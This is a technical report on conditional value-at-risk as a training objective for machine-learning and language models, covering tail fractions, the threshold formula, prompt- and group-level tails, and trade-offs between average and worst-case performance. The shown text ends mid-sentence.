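# Conditional value-at-risk as a training objective: how the tail fraction affects average and worst-case performance

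## What CVaR measures and what the tail fraction means

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst cases. The tail fraction, written α, is the share of all cases that count as the worst. At α = 0.1, for example, CVaR is the average loss over the worst tenth. Financial mathematicians developed the measure around 2000 to describe the risk of investment portfolios, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it as a training objective.

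Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve a score over a set of examples. The score may be a loss, where lower is better, or a reward, where higher is better. For a language model, an example usually starts with a prompt, the text that the model receives. Researchers often treat such a model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt. The reward for a response often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to stand in for human judgement. A reward with its sign flipped is a loss, so the definitions for losses also apply to rewards. With rewards, CVaR is the average of the lowest fraction α of rewards, and training tries to raise it.

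Ordinary training minimises the mean loss or maximises the mean reward ("average training" from here on; the textbook name is empirical risk minimisation). Suppose a model has these losses on ten prompts:

1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16

The mean is 4, the same as for a second model with a loss of exactly 4 on every prompt. Average training treats the two as equally good, although the first model does very badly on one prompt in ten. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give the example of a medical treatment policy, which has to work on average and also spare individual patients the worst outcomes. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that large datasets mix many subpopulations, such as demographic groups or collections of text, and that a low average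 loss does not guarantee a low loss on each of them.

### Value-at-risk, CVaR and the ten prompts

Value-at-risk (VaR) at α is the loss at the edge of the tail, or more exactly, the lowest threshold that at most a fraction α of the losses exceed. CVaR at α is the average of the losses in the tail. Their values for the ten prompts are as follows.

| Tail fraction α | Losses in the tail | VaR | CVaR |
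|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | – | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16, 8, 4, 3 and one of the 2s | 2 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 16 and 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 16 and half of the 8 | 8 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

At α = 1, the tail includes every loss, so CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks, CVaR rises or stays the same. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves this for any distribution of losses. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst loss. With ten prompts, it reaches the worst loss, 16, at α = 0.1 and stays there for smaller α, because no loss in the sample is higher.

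In the row for 0.15, the tail contains one and a half of the ten prompts. The exact definition counts the loss of 16 in full and the loss of 8 by half, then divides the total of 20 by 1.5, which gives a CVaR of 13.3. Software often rounds the number of prompts instead. The sample formula in Löhr and colleagues rounds up, which gives two prompts and a CVaR of 12. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) rounds down in its training problem, which gives one prompt and a CVaR of 16. The difference is negligible on a dataset of a million examples but can be large on a small batch.

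CVaR at α is also the average of VaR at u over all levels u between 0 and α. For the ten prompts at α = 0.2, VaR is 16 for levels below 0.1 and 8 for levels from 0.1 up to 0.2, so the average is again 12.

The tail here consists of prompts. The same calculation can be applied to many sampled responses to one prompt, but that gives a different training objective.

### Two conventions for α

Some papers specify CVaR by the tail fraction α, as this report does, and others by the confidence level 1 − α, which is the share of cases outside the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use confidence levels and name 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the common choices. These correspond to tail fractions of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

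It is easy to confuse the confidence level with the tail fraction, and the resulting error can be large. On the ten prompts, "CVaR at 0.9" is 16 if 0.9 is the confidence level, because it then averages only the worst tenth. If 0.9 is the tail fraction, it averages the worst nine prompts and comes to 4.3, barely above the mean.

Papers also differ in the letters and names they use. Rockafellar and Uryasev write the confidence level as β and use α for the loss threshold. Acerbi and Tasche call their α a "confidence level" but use it as the tail fraction, and Löhr and colleagues write the tail fraction as τ. It is safer to check where the measure becomes the plain mean. If this happens as the parameter goes to 1, the parameter is a tail fraction and needs no conversion. If it happens as the parameter goes to 0, the parameter is a confidence level, and subtracting it from 1 gives the tail fraction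 α.

### The threshold formula

Computing CVaR straight from the definition means finding the edge of the tail first and averaging beyond it second. That is awkward in training, because the edge moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that does both at once. For a random loss L,

CVaR at α = the minimum over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / α }

Here t is a trial threshold, E is the mean over all cases, and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not.

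For the ten prompts at α = 0.2, only two losses exceed a threshold of t = 4, by 4 and by 12. The mean excess over all ten prompts is 16/10 = 1.6. Dividing by 0.2 gives 8, and adding t gives 12, which matches the table. Every t from 4 to 8 gives this minimum, because any number in that range separates the two worst prompts from the other eight. Thresholds outside the range give higher values, such as 13.5 at t = 2 and 13 at t = 10. VaR is the lowest threshold that gives the minimum, so the same calculation also yields VaR.

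Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount. It also reduces the excess of every loss above t, so the second term falls by the same amount multiplied by the share of losses above t and divided by α. The sum therefore falls while more than a fraction α of the losses lie above t, and rises once fewer do. Its minimum is at the threshold where the worst fraction α of losses begins. There, the sum equals the threshold plus the average excess over it among the tail losses, which is the tail average.

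Training can therefore minimise over t and the model's parameters together. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that this joint minimum is the smallest CVaR that any parameters can reach. With a finite dataset, the mean in the formula becomes a sum over examples, so the objective looks much like an ordinary average of a clipped loss.

Many papers describe CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above VaR. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) also start from this description in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*. It is correct when losses vary continuously, but it can fail on a finite list. For the ten prompts at α = 0.2, VaR is 4, and the three losses at or above 4 average 9.3, while CVaR is 12. The 1999 paper assumed that the loss distribution has no jumps, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended the theory to discrete cases in *Conditional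 value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. The threshold formula holds for both kinds of distribution, so Mulumudi and colleagues use it for their analysis.

### Reweighting, and what it guarantees for subgroups

A third way to write CVaR is as a worst-case weighted average. The ordinary mean loss over ten prompts gives each prompt a weight of 0.1. CVaR at α is the highest weighted average loss that an adversary can reach by shifting weight towards examples with high losses, if the weights still sum to 1 and no example's weight grows by more than a factor of 1/α.

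At α = 0.2 the factor is 5, so no prompt may weigh more than 0.5. The adversary puts 0.5 on the loss of 16 and 0.5 on the loss of 8, which gives 12. At α = 0.15 the cap is two thirds. The adversary puts two thirds on 16 and only the remaining third on 8, which is why that prompt is split, and the result is 13.3. At α = 1 no weight can grow, so the result is the mean, 4.

Distributionally robust training means training a model against the worst reweighting of the data within a stated limit. CVaR is the case in which the limit is this cap of 1/α. Other versions limit the reweighting differently, but *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that a broad family of them amounts to worst-case mixtures of CVaR at different tail fractions.

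The reweighting form implies that the average loss of any group making up at least a fraction α of the data cannot exceed CVaR at α. The group's average loss is the result of spreading all the weight evenly over its members. If the group's share of the data is p, this multiplies each member's weight by 1/p, which is at most 1/α, so it is one of the reweightings the adversary can choose.

Suppose three of the ten prompts are medical questions, with losses of 2, 4 and 16. Their average loss is 7.3, which is below the CVaR of 12 at α = 0.2. The average loss of any group of two or more prompts can't exceed the CVaR, even if no one has labeled the group or thought of it.

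Researchers on group fairness and robustness use CVaR heavily. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes it as a way to bound the worst group's loss when the groups are unknown, provided that α is close to the smallest group's share of the data. *DORO* (2021) states the bound as a corollary, with α set to that share, and notes that training needs no other information about the groups.

The guarantee does not cover groups smaller than α. For example, the prompt with a loss of 16 is a group with a share of 0.1, and its loss is well above 12. The bound can also be loose, because the worst fifth of the data may be a mix of unrelated hard cases that doesn't resemble any meaningful group. A model can then have a high CVaR even though it performs acceptably on every group that anyone cares about.

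### Why CVaR and not VaR

VaR is simpler than CVaR, and banks used it long before CVaR was named. Its main defect is that it ignores how large the losses beyond it are. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst A% of cases and CVaR as the expected loss in those cases. If the worst loss in the example were 1,600 instead of 16, VaR at α = 0.2 would still be 4, while CVaR would jump from 12 to 804. Training a model to lower its VaR could therefore allow its very worst losses to grow without limit, because they would not affect its score.

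The other defect is more technical. CVaR is a coherent risk measure and VaR is not. Coherence is a short list of properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, which Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in the late 1990s. In terms of losses:

- Monotonicity: if one set of losses is never higher than another, case by case, its risk is not higher either.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.
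- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR breaks the last of these, as Acerbi and Tasche show with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose each bond loses 100 with probability 4%, with α = 0.05. Each bond alone has a VaR of 0 because it defaults less than 5% of the time. A portfolio of both loses 100 with probability 8%, so its VaR is 100, which is more than the sum of the two bonds' VaRs. The CVaR is 80 for each bond and 100 for the portfolio, which is less than the sum of 160.

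Subadditivity matters for training mostly because, together with positive homogeneity, it makes CVaR convex. If the loss on each example is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, then so is CVaR, and an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This guarantee does not hold for VaR. For neural networks it holds for neither measure, because their losses are not convex in the parameters.

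CVaR also changes smoothly with α. On the ten prompts, raising α from 0.19 to 0.2 lowers VaR from 8 to 4 but CVaR only from 12.2 to 12.

In VaR's favor, anyone can test a VaR forecast by counting how often losses exceed it. Critics in finance objected that CVaR allowed no such simple check. Bank regulators endorsed CVaR as VaR's successor in two consultation papers and proposed, as a compromise, to set capital by CVaR but run the tests on VaR. The *Risk* magazine column *Cutting edge* observed that this left the tail untested.

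### From finance to machine learning

Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2000 paper tested the method on a portfolio of large US stocks, small US stocks and government bonds, and also proved a result that is useful outside finance. If losses follow a normal distribution, CVaR equals the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation that depends only on α (about 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01). Among portfolios with the same expected return, minimising CVaR then picks the same portfolio as minimising variance. The tail adds information beyond the mean and standard deviation only when losses are not normally distributed, as in the ten prompts.

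Acerbi and Tasche compared several competing definitions of tail risk and proved that their own "expected shortfall" is the same quantity as CVaR for any loss distribution. It is also called average value-at-risk or superquantile. In *Expected shortfall and beyond*, Tasche (2002) singles out CVaR because, among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, it is the smallest that never falls below VaR.

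CVaR entered machine learning partly by accident. In 2000 Schölkopf and colleagues introduced the ν-support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes of points with a wide-margin boundary. Later work, including a 2016 paper by Gotoh and Takeda, showed that it can be interpreted as minimising the CVaR of a loss. In 2017 Fan and colleagues proposed training on the average of the k largest losses, the "average top-k loss". On a dataset of n examples this is CVaR at α = k/n, although their paper does not include this connection, as Curi and colleagues point out. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had meanwhile proposed minimising the single largest loss, which is the limit of CVaR as α goes to 0.

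Later work used CVaR deliberately in reinforcement learning (where a model learns from rewards for its actions), fairness research and the training of deep networks. Researchers still use it for new kinds of systems. For example, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which covers the software that surrounds AI agents, uses the threshold formula in discussing tail constraints and the protection of subgroups.

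## Prompts, responses and groups: what the tail is taken over

A language model's results vary because some prompts are harder than others, and because the model usually draws its responses at random, so two responses to the same prompt can differ in quality. "The worst 5%" can therefore mean the worst 5% of prompts, the worst 5% of responses to each prompt, or the worst 5% of all responses to all prompts.

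### Three objectives

Let L(x, y) be the loss when the model gives response y to prompt x. Each of the three meanings corresponds to a different objective:

- Prompt-level CVaR averages the loss over the responses to each prompt, then takes CVaR over prompts: CVaR over x of { E over y of L(x, y) }.
- Response-level CVaR takes CVaR over the responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts: E over x of { CVaR over y of L(x, y) }.
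- Pair-level CVaR pools all prompt-response pairs and takes CVaR once: CVaR over (x, y) of L(x, y).

At α = 1 they all equal the mean loss. For smaller α they can give completely different results. Consider two hypothetical models. Model P fails on every response to 5 of 100 prompts and never fails otherwise. Model Q fails on 5% of its responses to every prompt. With a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the results at α = 0.05 are as follows.

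| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prompt-level CVaR | 1 | 0.05 |
| Response-level CVaR | 0.05 | 1 |
| Pair-level CVaR | 1 | 1 |

P's five worst prompts always fail, so its prompt-level CVaR is 1. Q has an average loss of 0.05 on every prompt, so its prompt-level CVaR is 0.05. At the response level, P has a CVaR of 1 on five prompts and 0 on the other 95, which averages to 0.05. For Q, the worst 5% of responses to each prompt are all failures, so its response-level CVaR is 1. Failures make up 5% of all pairs for both models, so both have a pair-level CVaR of 1.

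A user whose question is among P's five bad prompts gains nothing by asking again, whereas with Q a second attempt fails only 5% of the time. Prompt-level training would concentrate on P's five bad prompts, but on Q it would amount to average training because no prompt is worse than the others. Response-level training would amount to average training on P. P's responses to any one prompt are all equally good or equally bad, so its response-level CVaR is 0.05 at every α.

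Pair-level CVaR is never lower than prompt-level or response-level CVaR. In the reweighting picture, the pair-level adversary can shift weight both between prompts and between responses to the same prompt. The prompt-level adversary can do only the first and the response-level adversary only the second, under the same cap of 1/α.

Prompt-level CVaR matches worst-prompt performance. When α is no larger than the share of a single prompt (0.01 in the example), it equals the average loss on the worst prompt. Response-level CVaR suits a developer who worries about rare bad responses to ordinary prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the response-level form for risk-averse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to raise a reward model's score.

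The number of responses per prompt can change which objective a developer is measuring. With one response per prompt, P and Q both show about five failures in a hundred, and the prompt-level calculation becomes the same as the pair-level one. Adding responses helps only gradually. With 20 per prompt, the 5% of Q's prompts with the highest observed loss would still show an average loss of about 0.17 instead of 0.05, because the calculation selects prompts that by chance had more failures in their sampled responses.

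Some evaluations measure the worst response directly. *PrefPO* (2026), which presents a method for improving prompts automatically, uses a score that counts a prompt as passed only if all 20 runs succeed. A prompt that works 95% of the time passes this test about 36% of the time. Q would therefore score about 36% and P 95%, although both fail equally often.

### The worst wording of a request

Users can ask for the same thing in many ways, so the tail can also consist of the worst wordings of one request. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called RobustAlpacaEval. They took 100 varied user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. A model's score is its win rate, the estimated probability that a judge model prefers its response to GPT-4 Turbo's. The worst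 score is the lowest over the eleven wordings of a request, averaged over all requests. The tail for each request is therefore one wording out of eleven, so α is 1/11, or about 0.09.

Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2%, with 54.9% on the best wordings and 9.4% on the worst. Across the seven models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, win rates on the best and worst wordings differed by 32 to 54 percentage points. Larger models in the Llama and Gemma families did better on average but were no more consistent across wordings.

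The worst score also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. For Llama-2-70B-chat, it was 21.0% with two wordings, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with eleven, and was still falling slowly. CVaR at a fixed α avoids this drift because extra wordings only make the estimate more precise.

Cao and colleagues then tried to predict which wording would be the worst, and mostly failed:

- The three Llama models shared the same worst wording on only 2% of requests, and all seven models almost never did.
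- Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, had no consistent relation to the score. Positive and negative correlations were about equally common.
- A small network trained on the model's hidden states (its internal representation of the prompt) did little better than chance at picking the better of two wordings.
- When the researchers asked the models to choose between the best and the worst wording, the most successful model, Llama-2-70B-chat, was right 59% of the time.

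Part of the gap may be noise. If each wording gets one random response, even model Q, for which no wording is worse than another, would show a gap of 43 points between worst and best. It would succeed on all eleven wordings for only 57% of requests but on at least one wording for practically every request.

If the same wordings did badly across models, that would be evidence that the differences between wordings are real. Cao and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and found 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven models. Both figures are only slightly above chance, since unrelated rankings give an average W of 0.5 for two models and 0.14 for seven, though Cao and colleagues read the Gemma figure as fairly consistent. Either each model has its own bad wordings, or much of the variation is random.

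Scoring can also exaggerate how much accuracy varies between prompts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates (fixed ways of phrasing a task). On one multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under conventional automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was only 0.005 when a language model judged the answers, because conventional scoring had marked many correct answers as wrong for their format.

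This does not explain the gaps in RobustAlpacaEval, where the scores already came from a judge model. Hua and colleagues' own data also show that a stable average can hide unstable answers. For 73% of questions, human annotators found that the answer was right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template. The models always gave their most likely output, so random sampling cannot have caused these changes. The changes nearly cancel in each template's average accuracy, but they would count in full if the tail were taken separately for each question.

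### Training against hard wordings

Existing remedies mostly failed to improve scores on the worst wordings in Cao and colleagues' tests. Llama-2-70B-chat's worst score fell from 9.4% to 1.0% when the model rewrote the prompts before answering, and to 8.0% when it was trained to respond consistently to different wordings. A voting method raised the worst score to 31.4% by averaging the model's next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings. Every wording then leads to the same response, so the worst score equals the average. But the method multiplies the computation required, and it lowered Llama-2-13B-chat's average score from 24.0% to 17.3%.

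Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, instead trained models against an approximation of the worst paraphrase. They first observed that paraphrases on which a model performs badly tend to lie far from the original request in the model's hidden states. This distance had a modest but usable rank correlation of 0.36 with the loss in quality.

Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), perturbs the model's hidden states instead of writing out paraphrases. It alternates two steps. The first makes the perturbation as large as possible while keeping the loss on the desired response within a small margin of its original value, so that the meaning is likely to survive. The second trains the model to produce the desired response despite the perturbation. LAP therefore trains on distant paraphrases rather than those with the highest loss, because the first step excludes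 perturbations that raise the loss beyond the margin.

Fu and Barez tested LAP on RobustAlpacaEval with a different judge, so their win rates cannot be compared with the earlier ones. The table shows their win rates as percentages.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, worst / average | LAP, worst / average | Best worst score among other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.44 / 15.39 | 1.99 / 15.48 | 3.09 |
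| Mistral-7B | 0.01 / 12.62 | 1.59 / 14.05 | 1.85 |
| Llama-2-13B (40 requests only) | 0.04 / 13.24 | 4.01 / 14.08 | 2.50 |

LAP beat ordinary fine-tuning on the worst wordings by 0.5 to 4 points without lowering the average, but on the two smaller models another method had a higher worst score than LAP. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Llama-3-8B's worst score was 4.98 with LAP and 1.99 without it, a larger difference than most in the table. The results are encouraging for the average but weak evidence that LAP in particular raises the worst case.

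A newer comparison suggests that a simpler approach, training on many prompt templates but using only one per batch, may achieve much of the benefit. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets with several templates each, then tested them on 11 datasets from new tasks. They scored responses from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference answer. Compared with training on a single template, this approach raised the score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B. Two specialised methods that add a loss term to make the model treat equivalent prompts alike mostly did no better.

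On Llama-3.1-8B, however, several of the multi-template methods lowered the worst-template score. Putting all templates for an example in the same batch narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates, but mainly by lowering the best template's score. After every method, the gap was still 40–57% of performance.

These methods all minimise the average loss over varied wordings, not the loss in the tail, so they are the natural baseline for tail training on wordings. A fair test would use the same set of wordings for both approaches and change only α.

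Other recent work defines the worst case over variations in the prompt or over groups of data. *TPO* (2026) trains on human preferences while perturbing the prompt's word embeddings and shifting weight between groups of data. *Beyond Magic Words* leaves the model unchanged and searches for prompts that still work under difficult paraphrases. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) chooses a weighted mix of system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to improve the worst result across groups of differently phrased questions. It reports almost no change in average quality.

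### Groups and topics

Group-level CVaR has the same form as prompt-level CVaR. It averages the loss within each group and then takes CVaR over the groups, weighted by size. Suppose three topics make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the data and have average losses of 6, 5 and 2. The mean loss is 3.3. At α = 0.2, each topic's weight can grow at most fivefold, so the adversary puts 0.5 on the smallest topic and 0.5 on the middle one, which gives a CVaR of 5.5.

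Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* why averaging within groups can be necessary. They trained small language models on a mixture of Yelp reviews and news, then tested them on reviews only. A model trained only on reviews reached a test perplexity of 32, where lower is better. When they added enough news to make reviews 10% of the data, training on the average loss gave 43, because it favours the more common kind of text.

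CVaR over individual sentences made this problem far worse, although it should have helped, since it protects any group that makes up at least α of the data. At α = 0.2, perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture of reviews and news. The sentences with the highest loss were largely ungrammatical or disjointed, and training on them shifted the model's predictions toward such text, which no realistic test would consist of.

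Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics with a standard clustering method and took CVaR over the topics. Averaging within topics removes most of the influence of the bad sentences. If 2% of the sentences in every topic are garbled, an adversary who reweights individual sentences at α = 0.2 can raise their share to 10%, while one who reweights whole topics leaves it at 2%.

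News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, so its loss stays higher even for an excellent model. With the raw loss, CVaR over topics therefore concentrated almost entirely on news. Oren and colleagues also subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of how hard the topic is, which they got from a simple model of word pairs. The tail then contained the topics on which the model fell furthest short of what was achievable.

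With both changes, perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with average training. On hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data, it was 4 points lower. When reviews dominated the training data and α matched their share, the method raised perplexity very little, if at all. A poorly chosen α raised it by 2 to 3 points. When reviews made up 10% of the data, topic CVaR beat average training at every small α tested.

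These models were small by today's standards, and each change was tested on essentially one mixture of texts. But the reason sentence-level CVaR failed applies more generally, because a tail taken over single examples will include any faulty examples in the dataset that have high losses.

Grouping by topic also removes protection for groups that nobody has identified, because CVaR over topics covers only shifts in the mix of those topics. If a model serves speakers of one dialect badly and they write about all ten topics, averaging within each topic hides their losses.

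*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning models. It averages the loss over several responses to each prompt, groups the prompts by their current difficulty, and lets an adversary shift weight between the groups. The groups change as the model improves, so nobody has to define them by topic in advance. Reweighting still requires losses that differ between groups, and those differences may disappear once a network has memorised its training examples.

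## How the tail fraction trades average against worst-case performance

Evaluating one finished model at several values of the tail fraction α changes only the measurement. Training a separate model at each α also changes the model, so the result depends on what the available models can do.

### One model measured at several tail fractions

For a single model, CVaR never falls as α shrinks, because narrowing the tail removes its smallest losses. If no loss is negative, halving α at most doubles CVaR, because the tail's contribution to the mean, α times CVaR, cannot grow as the tail narrows.

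A curve of performance against tail fraction describes a model more fully than any single point on it. *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) evaluates optimisation algorithms in this way, from the average case to the worst case.

How far CVaR can lie above the mean depends on how much the losses vary. If σ is their standard deviation, then

CVaR at α ≤ mean + σ√((1 − α)/α)

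The tail average exceeds the mean by at most σ√((1 − α)/α), where α is the tail fraction and σ is the standard deviation. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the tightest bound that uses only the mean and standard deviation. If the tail average lies d above the mean, the other cases must average αd/(1 − α) below it. These two gaps alone produce a variance of αd²/(1 − α). The total variance σ² is at least that large, and solving for d gives the bound.

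CVaR reaches the bound when all losses in the tail are equal and all losses outside it are equal. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the same two-valued distribution as the worst case for VaR. Model P from the previous section is an example, because it always fails on 5 of 100 prompts and never on the rest. Its mean loss is 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.218, so the bound at α = 0.05 is 1, which equals its CVaR.

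Most models have less extreme losses. Nguyen and colleagues also derive smaller limits for distributions with a known shape. The table shows how many standard deviations CVaR can lie above the mean. The values for the normal distribution are exact.

| Tail fraction α | Any distribution | Symmetric | Symmetric with one peak | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.24 | 2.11 | 1.75 |
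| 0.01 | 9.95 | 7.07 | 6.67 | 2.67 |

At α = 0.5, the shape of the loss distribution hardly matters, and CVaR is within one standard deviation of the mean for every model. At α = 0.01, the general bound on how far CVaR can exceed the mean is almost four times the value for a normal distribution, so the mean and standard deviation are a poor guide to the tail. The losses on the ten prompts from the first section have a standard deviation of 4.47. At α = 0.1, their true CVaR is 16, compared with 11.8 from the normal formula and a general upper bound of 17.4.

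The bound needs the true mean and standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it is not a safe limit when both are estimated from data. For instance, if the sample doesn't include a rare and very large loss, the estimated standard deviation won't reflect it.

### What exact training guarantees

Suppose that average training finds the parameters with the lowest possible mean loss, and that tail training finds those with the lowest possible CVaR at α. Both use the same prompts and choose from the same set of possible parameters. By the definition of a minimum, no other parameters in the set have a lower CVaR at α than the tail-trained model, and the average-trained model is one of the alternatives. The same reasoning applies to the mean, with the roles reversed. Therefore:

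- CVaR at α of the tail-trained model ≤ CVaR at α of the average-trained model
- mean of the average-trained model ≤ mean of the tail-trained model

So exact tail training cannot worsen CVaR at its own α, and it cannot improve the mean.

Tail training can raise the mean loss by at most σ√((1 − α)/α), where σ is the standard deviation of the average-trained model's losses. This follows from the bound above, because the tail-trained model's mean is at most its own CVaR, which is at most the average-trained model's CVaR. The limit is one standard deviation at α = 0.5, three at α = 0.1 and almost ten at α = 0.01, but the actual increase is often much smaller.

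There is no trade-off if the same parameters minimise both the mean loss and the CVaR. Curi and colleagues mention the extreme case of a network that fits every example perfectly, so its mean loss and CVaR are both zero.

### An example with three models

The guarantees cover only the mean and CVaR at the training α. At other tail fractions, a model trained on CVaR can do worse than one trained on the mean. Suppose that 90% of prompts are common, 9% are hard and 1% are very hard, and that a developer can choose among three models.

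| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on common prompts (90%) | 1 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Loss on hard prompts (9%) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss on very hard prompts (1%) | 20 | 22 | 6 |
| Mean (α = 1) | 1.55 | 1.57 | 4.11 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 20 | 22 | 6 |

Average training selects A, tail training at α = 0.1 selects B, and tail training at α = 0.01 selects C.

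B is much better than A on the worst tenth of prompts and barely worse on average, but it is worse on the very hard prompts. At α = 0.1, hard prompts make up nine tenths of the tail and very hard prompts make up the rest. B's loss is 2 lower than A's on the hard prompts and 2 higher on the very hard ones, so the improvement counts nine times as much as the deterioration in the tail average.

C has by far the lowest loss on very hard prompts, but its loss on common prompts is four times A's. A developer should therefore choose C only if they care about the worst 1% and not the average.

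Computing CVaR for every α shows that training selects A only above α = 0.9, B between 0.09 and 0.9, and C below 0.09. An α of 0.1 is therefore close to the switch from B to C, which would raise the mean from 1.57 to 4.11. B is better than A only for evaluation α between 0.02 and 0.9, where its CVaR is lower. Outside that range, its CVaR is higher.

Lowering the training α can sometimes improve the mean loss. With the same mix of prompts, take a model with losses of 5, 5 and 9 and another with losses of 1, 6 and 8. At α = 0.1, tail training selects the first model, whose CVaR is 5.4 against the second's 6.2. At α = 0.01, it selects the second, whose CVaR is 8 against the first's 9. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore reduces the mean loss from 5.04 to 1.52. The guarantee covers only comparisons between a tail-trained model and the average-trained one, not between two tail-trained models.

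### New data and imperfect optimisation

Both guarantees assume that training reaches the exact minimum. They cover only the training prompts, so they may not hold on new ones.

Suppose the developer chooses between A, B and C using a random sample of 100 prompts. About 37% of such samples contain no very hard prompt. In those samples, the tail at α = 0.01 is a single hard prompt, on which A, B and C have losses of 5, 3 and 5, respectively. Tail training therefore selects B, although B's true CVaR at 0.01 is 22, the highest of the three.

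The theoretical guarantees get weaker as α shrinks. For losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues bound the difference between CVaR on a sample and true CVaR by an amount that grows as 1/α. Mulumudi and colleagues study losses with heavy tails, where extreme values are relatively common, and prove that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this dependence on 1/α. They also show that one additional observation can change which model has the lowest CVaR on the sample, even if one model is clearly the best on the full distribution.

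These are worst-case results, and the gap measured in an experiment may not follow them. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) compared CVaR on training and validation data at tail fractions of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The gap between the two did not grow consistently as the tail narrowed. But the experiment measured the same models at every tail fraction, so it does not test what happens when a developer chooses a model because its tail loss is low.

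Either inequality can fail even on the training data if optimisation is imperfect. Developers also tend to judge a model by a different measure from the one they train on. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, reported that on some classification tasks, tail training gave higher accuracy than standard algorithms for average training. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because a classifier can have a higher mean loss and still get more answers right.

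Curi and colleagues observed the opposite problem in their classification tests. Minimising the threshold formula directly gave a low CVaR but poor accuracy, because the model's predictions were close to uniform. With ten classes, a model that gives each class a probability of 10% has a logarithmic loss of 2.3 on every example, so its CVaR is 2.3 at every α. Such a model never makes a confident mistake, but it is useless as a classifier. Their algorithm, which gradually shifts its sampling towards difficult examples, reached about the same accuracy as training on the average loss, with a lower CVaR. The choice of optimiser can therefore matter as much as the choice of α.

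### When a tail-training step also lowers the mean

The guarantee about the mean applies to the model at the end of training. During training, a single step can lower both the mean and CVaR if the model has not yet reached the minimum of either.

Training moves the parameters in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Average training uses the gradient of the loss averaged over all examples, while CVaR training averages it over only the tail.

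This follows from the threshold formula, where a small change in the parameters affects the term E[(L − t)₊]/α only through examples with losses above the threshold t. Each of these examples contributes its gradient divided by α, and they make up a fraction α of the data, so the result is their average gradient. The best threshold also shifts, but at the minimum a small shift in t has no first-order effect. The argument fails if examples tie at the threshold, because it is then unclear which of them belong to the tail. Soma and Yoshida note that CVaR may not be differentiable even if every individual loss is.

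Let g_tail be the average gradient over the tail and g_rest the average gradient over all other examples. The gradient of the mean is then α g_tail + (1 − α) g_rest. A tail-training step of small size η changes the parameters by −η g_tail, which changes the mean loss by approximately

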